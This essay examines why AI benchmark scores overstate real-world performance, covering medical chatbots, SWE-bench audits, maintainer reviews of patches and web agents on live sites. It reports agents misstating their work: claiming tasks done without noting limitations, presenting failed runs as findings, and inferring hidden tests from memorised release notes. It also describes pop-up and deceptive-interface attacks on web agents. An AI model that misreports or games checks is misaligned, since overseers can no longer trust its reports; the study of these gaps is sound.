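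The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the most worrying example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

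Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

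Only the earlier loss, of 26 points, resembles the cooperation gaps in previous sections, because it reflects how much worse the model's own output became when a person supplied the facts. Even that figure is partly due to what people asked. The model on its own was always asked for a list of possible illnesses, whereas a participant might ask only whether to take a painkiller. The later loss concerns what people did with the output. Unlike a customer-service agent, which can change a booking itself, a medical chatbot depends on the user to act on its advice.

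### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models' exam scores were higher than participants' scores for identifying conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their scores for choosing the level of care in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard, although some scores were based on very few questions, including only six about tinnitus.

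The researchers then had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations. They instructed it to use lay language and not to invent symptoms. Each time, it received the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions.

| | Model given the scenario | Simulated participants | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

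The simulation therefore reproduced more than half of the drop in naming conditions but none of the drop in choosing care. It was worse at predicting results for individual scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated participants chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas human participants varied. Simulated customers had a similar weakness in the shop tasks.

Bean and colleagues used a regression to measure how well the simulated score for a scenario predicted the human score. A slope of 1 would mean that when the simulated score was ten points higher, the human score was also ten points higher on average. For level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which suggests no relationship, but with ten scenarios per model the estimates are very uncertain. For Command R+, the margin of error was ±0.51,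 so a moderate relationship remains possible.

### An AI doctor and an informant that does not lie

When patients leave out information, a chatbot could ask for it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system built to do this. The system has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

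MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

No patient answered the system's questions. In an earlier version of the test, which Nori and colleagues described in 2025, a language model called the Gatekeeper answered them. It had the entire case file, including the diagnosis, and gave out facts only when the system or the physician asked for them. It withheld scans until someone ordered them, refused vague requests and did not interpret results.

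When the file did not contain the answer, the Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but from this the questioner could infer that the line of inquiry was probably wrong. The designers then had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussion, they decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

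The Gatekeeper is less forthcoming than most patients, who usually volunteer something. In other ways it is far more helpful, because it has access to the whole history, replies in clinical language and has no reason to hide anything. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer directly, the Gatekeeper confirmed it, and MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis after tests and a consultation costing an estimated $795. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Thinking to ask about hand sanitizer was an achievement, but a real patient might have denied drinking it.

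Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised multiple-choice medical tests because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Microsoft's test is a clear improvement on them, but each case in the 2025 version still opens with a short summary. One describes a man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, and includes a finding from his lung images and the percentage of his blood made up of red cells, neither of which somebody typing at home would have.

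The physicians questioned the same Gatekeeper, so its truthful answers helped both sides. But the physicians could not see the patient, and they worked alone, without the specialists they might normally consult. Nori and colleagues also note that none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the 304 cases do not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. This limitation matters more for a public chatbot than for a hospital specialist, because more of the chatbot's users have harmless complaints, such as an ordinary sore throat.

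### Newer models and real emergency cases

A model's score need not collapse with real patients if a professional collects the facts. Researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model information from emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in stages as their care progressed. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. According to R&D World, those figures are from check-in, when information was scarcest, and the model's lead was smaller later on.

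These were real illnesses, and the cases had not been tidied up for teaching. But the model read information that hospital staff had gathered, and never had to get it from a frightened person. The result is good evidence that the model can work with incomplete notes. It does not measure a cooperation gap, because nobody ran the same cases with the patients typing to the model themselves.

Newer models still have some trouble when they have only part of the information about a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2026 study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, of 21 models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. The researchers revealed 29 standardised cases in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but all performed poorly at listing the conditions that might explain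 the symptoms. A person at home needs that list, and the models did poorly at it even though no patient in the study had left out information.

### Whether to blame the user

The Oxford results may partly reflect failures of the users or the chat interface rather than of the models. The models could produce the right answers, and often did. Participants who saw a relevant condition in the conversation but left it out of their answer did not need a more knowledgeable model. The researchers also used an ordinary chat interface. One that asked for the start, location and severity of each symptom might have recovered much of the missing information.

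Lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because trained doctors have trouble too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone, even though there was no badly worded message to cause the problem. Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain why the control group, which had no more training than the chatbot users, did better at naming conditions with a search engine and some trusted websites.

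Some failures that look like poor user skill are also failures of the model. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot needs to be able to do the same. If a model offers two conditions, one of them wrong, and doesn't make clear which is more likely, it leaves a difficult decision to a user who is poorly equipped to make it. In their public summary, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. Their data support that comparison for naming conditions, but the groups did about equally well at identifying the right level of care.

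All three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and models from late 2026 are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A stronger model might ask better questions and commit to one recommendation, which would reduce both losses. Or it might only score higher when given the full scenario, which would widen the gap.

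Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. EconoTimes reports that the company gave no start date. The study would test whether the system can get the facts from a patient who forgets, misunderstands or conceals them. To find out whether patients follow good advice, the researchers would also have to record what patients decide to do.

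## Coding benchmarks with clear requests and automatic tests

Programmers who report a software fault usually know what to describe, unlike most patients, and some have already found the cause. The best-known tests of AI coding agents take their requests from reports like these. A program then grades the agent's code by running it, without checking whether it is readable or fits the rest of the project. Clear requests and this limited grading can therefore make the agent's job easier than it would be in a software company.

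### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Anyone can read these projects' code and propose changes to it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Someone who finds a fault files an "issue" that describes it. A programmer then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a "pull request". A maintainer reviews the patch and, if satisfied, merges it into the project.

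One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The person who filed the issue explained this and suggested a better pattern. Django merged a patch that replaced the dollar sign with a code that matches only at the very end of the text.

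OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. It never sees the unit tests that decide the result. A unit test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the outcome with the expected one. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. For Django, such a test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that the code rejects it. Other tests pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else. The agent's patch has to pass all of the tests.

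Like τ-bench's database check, this grading covers only the end result. The tests usually come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so developers wrote them to check that patch rather than every other way of fixing the fault.

### Removing the unclear issues

Many of the original tasks were unfair to the agent. Some issues were vague enough for a programmer to read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people judging each one independently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the number of reviewers as 93 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution, with some tasks flagged for both. OpenAI assembled SWE-bench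 Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from those that passed the review.

The best score for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33% on the new one. Clearer requests can't explain the whole increase, because the reviewers also removed unfair tests.

The filtering made SWE-bench a better test of programming skill but a less representative sample of what people ask for, because it left only the issues that users had explained well. Real users had also written the vague issues, and maintainers had dealt with them, often by asking the author what was wrong. An agent in SWE-bench can't ask anyone, so keeping those issues would have tested it on guesswork.

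### The same bugs, described less helpfully

Three studies from 2025 made requests less helpful while keeping the underlying task. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues) removed details from the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents worked in three conditions: with the full issue, with the shortened issue, and with the shortened issue plus a simulated user who knew the full version and could answer questions. Being able to ask questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the shortened issue alone. For example, a rise from 20% to about 35% would be an increase of that size.

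The models were poor at telling which requests were incomplete, so an agent that has to decide for itself whether to ask may miss much of the benefit. The simulated user also had the missing details, but a developer who wrote a careless request might not remember them.

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), in *Saving SWE-Bench*, studied how developers write to a popular coding assistant and rewrote the formal issues in that style. In an invented example, the Django issue might become "usernames with a newline on the end get through, pls fix", without the explanation of the dollar sign or the suggested pattern. The researchers concluded that the formal issues overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% on public benchmarks, but by about 10–16% on a private set of tasks in another language, C#.

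The figure for the public tasks probably combines the effect of a less helpful request with the effect of memorization. SWE-bench's issues and patches have been online for years, and models have learned some of them in training. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task's ID and a fragment of its description, the model reproduced the exact fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the Django username task from the task's ID alone. Rewording an issue may remove phrases that trigger this recall. Models are less likely to have seen the private tasks, so 10–16% is probably closer to the effect of the wording itself, although the change of programming language makes the comparison imperfect.

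In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, and split them into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several messages. On average, models performed 39% worse than when they received the full instructions at the start. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from revealing the instructions gradually rather than from rewording them. The models tended to attempt an answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions when later messages contradicted them.

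The missing information always arrived in the end, as it did with the unhelpful customers in Shim and colleagues' study. The coding tasks were also much smaller than those in SWE-bench, where an agent can learn a lot from the project's existing code. An agent working on those larger tasks might depend less on the user, or its wrong assumptions might have longer to cause damage. None of the three studies tested the models of late 2026.

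### Tests that reject correct work

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

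The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails before the tests check what the function does.

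In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the agent had not been asked to do. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The task describes only the third, but the tests check all three. A human who fixed only the third issue would have done exactly what the description requested.

These tests hinder the agent, so a score that includes them is too low. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to have errors. The flawed tasks it found number 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed.

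A model can pass an unfair test by remembering relevant facts from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from the release notes and used it to infer what the hidden tests would check.

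In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found similar results.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automatic filter flagged them |
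| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (AI agents and a researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27%, 34% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the faults helped the agent being tested, because the tests checked too little and an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had this fault, while OpenAI's AI agents put the figure at 4.1% in a parallel review.

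The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could account for some of those passes. In other cases the model may have guessed what an unfair test required, or remembered it.

### Asking the maintainers

The tests' leniency is harder to measure, because someone has to read the patches that passed. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes asking four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers normally review patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a tool for running tests. The patches addressed 95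 issues and came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

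So these reviewers rejected about a third of the work that earlier reviewers had accepted. Some may have had stricter standards, and reviewers often disagree about style. METR therefore treated a 68% merge rate as full marks. If maintainers merged 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the scores from the tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points. Together, these two figures imply the following averages for the five models:

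| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 58% |
| Maintainers, unadjusted | 23% |
| Maintainers, adjusted | 33% |

Both scores are for the same patches, so the grader alone causes this cooperation gap. The tests are cooperative because they don't check most of what a maintainer cares about. Maintainers want a project they can keep running, which makes them non-cooperative.

The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%. The gap would be 16 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If they accepted those more readily, the baseline and the gap are both too high.

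Other features of the study favoured the AI patches. Maintainers normally expect new code to come with new tests, but METR told them to ignore this. It also removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader. However, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks because the code was too old.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected. In a side check of 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, it found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may come from sampling, since OpenAI searched among tasks that its model kept failing, and METR did not choose its 31 patches at random. OpenAI's count allows a rough correction. If the tests wrongly failed the agent on 16% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged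 those patches as often as the ones that passed (about 40% of the time), the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large figure for pytest may reflect one strict person. The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed the tests without fixing the fault. A better set of tests could easily catch only the last two problems.

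The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 4 Opus was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce a patch that maintainers would merge. But on many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus wrote working code that maintainers rejected only for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, which the tests could not detect.

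METR also converted the scores into a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' scores. Both figures involve some extrapolation, because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not that the maintainers' scores are also improving more slowly than the test scores, because that result depended on which models it included.

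An earlier, smaller study had a starker result. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong.

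The staff were not maintainers of those projects, which have unusually high standards. They also counted missing tests as a fault, but the maintainers in the later study did not. "None of 15" therefore can't be used to estimate how often a typical company would accept such work.

### Grading AI by an employer's standard

Epoch AI has taken this further by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would an employee's. *The Epoch Brief*, by Mantell and Stewart (2026), describes the first round, published in October 2026. Six models did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

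Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the joint highest score, 65%. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, and 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other language models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report would probably have passed the work, but an experienced researcher would see that the conclusion was wrong.

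A second round followed on 17 November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month.

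The result "none on any task" partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks, because removing the tasks that models can do leaves only those they fail. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch's results also don't measure a cooperation gap. No automatic grader scored the same work, and Epoch's tasks are more open-ended than fixing a bug, so they differ from SWE-bench in difficulty as well as in the strictness of the grader. The results are better evidence about how models rank. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the benchmark index, but an employer with Epoch's standards would find one much more useful than the other.

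### Whether revision would close the gap

Human programmers seldom get a patch accepted at the first attempt, and they revise it when a reviewer asks for changes. The agents in METR's studies could not revise their patches in response to feedback, so the comparison with human practice is unfair to them. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

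Much of what the reviewers disliked looks easy to fix. An agent that has forgotten the documentation can write it when someone points this out. *Ambig-SWE* suggests that agents use answers well once they have them. In METR's 2025 study, four patches passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get each one ready to merge. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average for the study's tasks, so a working patch may have been a useful start.

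But many patches needed more than minor fixes. In the maintainer study, METR also counted a patch as successful if the reviewer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached that level. The models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests.

Some evidence also comes from tests that allowed revision. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that early in 2026, a researcher there had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article about a dataset. After two rounds of staff comments, the researcher still wanted to rewrite the article from scratch. That is only one article, and METR's early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers is more relevant because it tested coding. The developers could correct the AI's work or ask it to try again, but they took longer with AI than without it. Models have improved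 a great deal since both tests, so the results might well be different now.

Letting an agent revise its patch after feedback also changes what the score measures. A maintainer who explains what is wrong with the patch becomes a cooperative counterpart. The success rate will rise, but the maintainer now does some of the work. If two agents both reach 90% after revision, one that needs a single comment is more useful than one that needs an hour of a maintainer's time.

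An agent could save the reviewer time by criticising its own work before handing it in. This would help most with faults a model can recognise, such as missing documentation. It might help less with faults of judgement. In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

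## Web agents on copied sites and on the live web

A web agent operates a browser by clicking and typing. The sites it uses belong to other people, who redesign them without notice and may not want automated visitors, whereas nobody else changes a coding agent's files while it edits them. A designer can test a web agent on copies of sites or on the real ones.

### Copies and live sites

The simplest copy is a set of saved pages. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, consists of pages saved while people did tasks on real sites, so an agent that takes a different route soon needs a page that nobody saved. WebArena has working replicas that an agent can explore, but of only five sites. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 invented sites with 369 tasks. Every test starts from the same state, and a program can check what the agent did from a log of its requests.

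WebVoyager instead sends agents to 15 live sites. Live sites have real menus, prices and pop-ups, but the tasks go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of 650 Mind2Web tasks checked on the live web were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now past. Testers replace these with dates they choose, and a date further ahead can take more clicks in a calendar. Sites also vary by location, and may show a cookie consent banner to visitors from the European Union but not to Americans.

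A consent banner or a new layout is non-cooperative. The owner has a business to run or a law to obey, and the agent has to cope. Other obstacles are uncooperative:

- Bot blocking keeps automated visitors out, sometimes with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.
- Manipulative design, often called "dark patterns", steers visitors into purchases, subscriptions or disclosures they did not want.
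- Planted instructions are text that somebody has put on a page to make an agent do something its user did not ask for.

A consent banner becomes manipulative if the site's owner hides the button for refusing. But an uncooperative site is not necessarily doing anything wrong. A ticket seller, for example, may block bots to protect its human customers.

A copied site usually has none of these obstacles unless the designer adds them. It can still be harder than the original in one respect, because an agent working on saved pages loses credit for taking a sensible route that nobody recorded.

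### From nearly 90% to 61% and 30%

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, including 87% for OpenAI's web agent, Operator. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were that good and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. At least two people graded each attempt from the screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. The researchers also tried their own automatic grader with two different language models.

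| Agent | Success rate, graded by people | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Operator's score was 26 points below OpenAI's figure, and Browser Use, which had also claimed nearly 90%, dropped by almost 60.

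Much of the difference in scores comes from WebVoyager's easier tasks. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that only searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer. It solved 51% of the tasks in a sample from WebVoyager and 22% in a sample from Online-Mind2Web. On Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 90.4% and Operator 83.1%, about the same as the earlier claims.

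Lenient grading also contributed. WebVoyager's automatic grader reads the agent's closing message, which sometimes describes work the agent has not done. On the new tasks, the GPT-4o version of this grader agreed with people only 74% of the time and often passed failed attempts. Browser Use's claim of nearly 90% relied on WebVoyager's grader. Xue and colleagues' grader ignores the closing message, but with GPT-4o it still overrated all six agents, by 7.8 points on average and by 10.5 for Operator.

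Akkil and colleagues provide a rough check on both explanations. They revised WebVoyager, keeping 15 sites but clarifying the tasks and replacing trivial ones, and had people grade the results. Operator scored 68.6%, which accounts for about 18 of its 26 lost points without a wider range of sites. Because the tasks and the grading changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to those 18 points. The rest could come from harder tasks, different sites or both.

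Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection, so resistance from the sites can explain very little of the well-known drop. Wrong or missing filters and sort orders made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, on sites that neither helped nor resisted. Most of the drop is therefore not a cooperation gap in the sense used here.

The test was stricter than ordinary use in two ways. The researchers told agents not to use Google Search, which few real users would forbid, although Akkil and colleagues point out that companies often restrict agents to approved sites. The researchers also stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps, so some attempts may have failed only because of this limit.

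### Scores in 2026

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen considerably since then, but the size of the increase depends on the grader. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, reports 97% for Browser Use on all 300 tasks and lists 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Müller runs Browser Use, which built the grader itself. According to Müller, OpenAI published neither its grader nor its results for individual tasks.

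The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, asks developers to use the standard grader and to leave out anything the agent says about its own work. Müller objects that this grader relies on screenshots, so it treats data as invented when an agent extracted it with code. The objection is fair, but a company that grades its own agent has an interest in a high score.

Other 2026 comparisons give lower figures. *HyWe* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 74.7%. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reports that the largest version of MolmoWeb 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, scored 75.3% with GPT-6 Luna as the grader. The same comparison puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.8%, while Müller's list has that model at 86% with different software around it. The software and the grader can thus shift one model's score by about 20 points.

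Odysseys, a newer live-web benchmark, has longer tasks that span several sites. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 77.5% with the paper's new interface and 33.5% when working from screenshots.

Agents do best on sites that suit their tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which they saw only as screenshots. Several models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. These apps are live commercial software, but they are about as cooperative as websites can be, since their makers designed them for this kind of work and the files were already in the agent's folder. The agents were less reliable in describing their own work. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, they reported the job as done without mentioning any limitation,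 which supports the leaderboard's rule about ignoring what agents say.

### Adding pop-ups to unchanged tasks

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024) tested agents on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks, with and without pop-ups. The pop-ups cut the success rate by 47%, and agents clicked them in 86% of the steps where they appeared.

The experimenters ignored these clicks, so an agent that clicked a pop-up lost only one of its 15 or 30 steps and could continue. On a real site, the click might have led to a fraudulent page, so ignoring it biases the measured loss downward. But the pop-ups also appeared whenever the screen had room for one, far more often than on most sites, which biases the loss upward.

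*WAREX* (2025) added a deceptive pop-up to 112 existing web tasks, and clicking it led to a fake site. GPT-4o clicked in 97% of the tasks, GPT-OSS in 98% and Qwen2.5-VL in 87%. GPT-4o reported a problem at the start in three tasks and later in 88, usually after it had clicked.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that manipulative design steered agents to the outcome its designer wanted in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. *SusBench* (2025) added such designs to real sites and found that the result depended on how the agent read the page, so the same page can mislead one agent more than another. Browser Use agents, which receive the page's underlying code and labelled buttons as well as a picture, avoided pop-up advertisements better than people did, probably because the labels revealed a close button that was hard to see. But the labels left out the word "Advertisement"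 above a disguised advert, and agents that worked from pictures alone did better on that design, by almost 40 points in some comparisons.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, the closest thing to a 2026 replication, tested five agents in online shops. GPT-5.1 largely resisted pop-ups and banners, while the older GPT-4o often clicked on them. But GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice when a shop changed the price during the purchase or redirected it to another site. It had the highest completion rate on the price-change tasks, 59%, partly because it went ahead and paid. GPT-4o, when given a different prompt, stopped in about 12% of these tasks. A grader that checks only for a completed order would have scored GPT-5.1 higher, even though it let the shop overcharge its user.

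GPT-5.1 was several releases old by December 2026, so these results may not hold for the newest agents. They suggest that an agent's resistance to one trick is poor evidence that it will resist another.

### How often sites refuse agents

An agent can also fail because a site blocks it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites blocks agents that identify themselves as AI. Most of these blocks are not mentioned in any published policy, and they disappear when the same agent identifies itself as an ordinary browser. The blocks also change what agents tell their users on most of the affected pages.

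*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reached a similar figure by another method. Of 555 sites, 119 challenged or refused at least one of two automated test visitors. At 61 of those, the block came from the same bot-management company, so many site owners may have accepted its default settings without considering AI agents. If the company changed those defaults, web agents' scores could change suddenly even if the agents stayed the same.

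These are shares of sites, and a benchmark's tasks may be concentrated on sites that are more or less likely to allow agents. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that nine sites in Online-Mind2Web blocked their agent. They dropped those sites, leaving 280 of the 300 tasks, and warned that the resulting scores are not comparable with scores on the full set.

### Failure, exclusion or a separate figure

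Evaluations differ in how they handle refusals by websites. Akkil and colleagues found that some earlier WebVoyager tests counted CAPTCHAs as failures, some removed the tasks, and others did not disclose what they did. Müller complains that many companies remove tasks they consider impossible before reporting a score.

The following example uses Pham-Dinh and colleagues' 280 open tasks and 20 blocked ones, but the results are invented. Agent A declares that it is an AI and stops when a site blocks it. Agent B presents itself as an ordinary browser and gets into every site.

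| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, 280 open tasks | 210 | 204 |
| Completed, 20 tasks on refusing sites | 0 | 12 |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 210/300 = 70% | 216/300 = 72% |
| Score if the 20 tasks are excluded | 210/280 = 75% | 204/280 = 73% |

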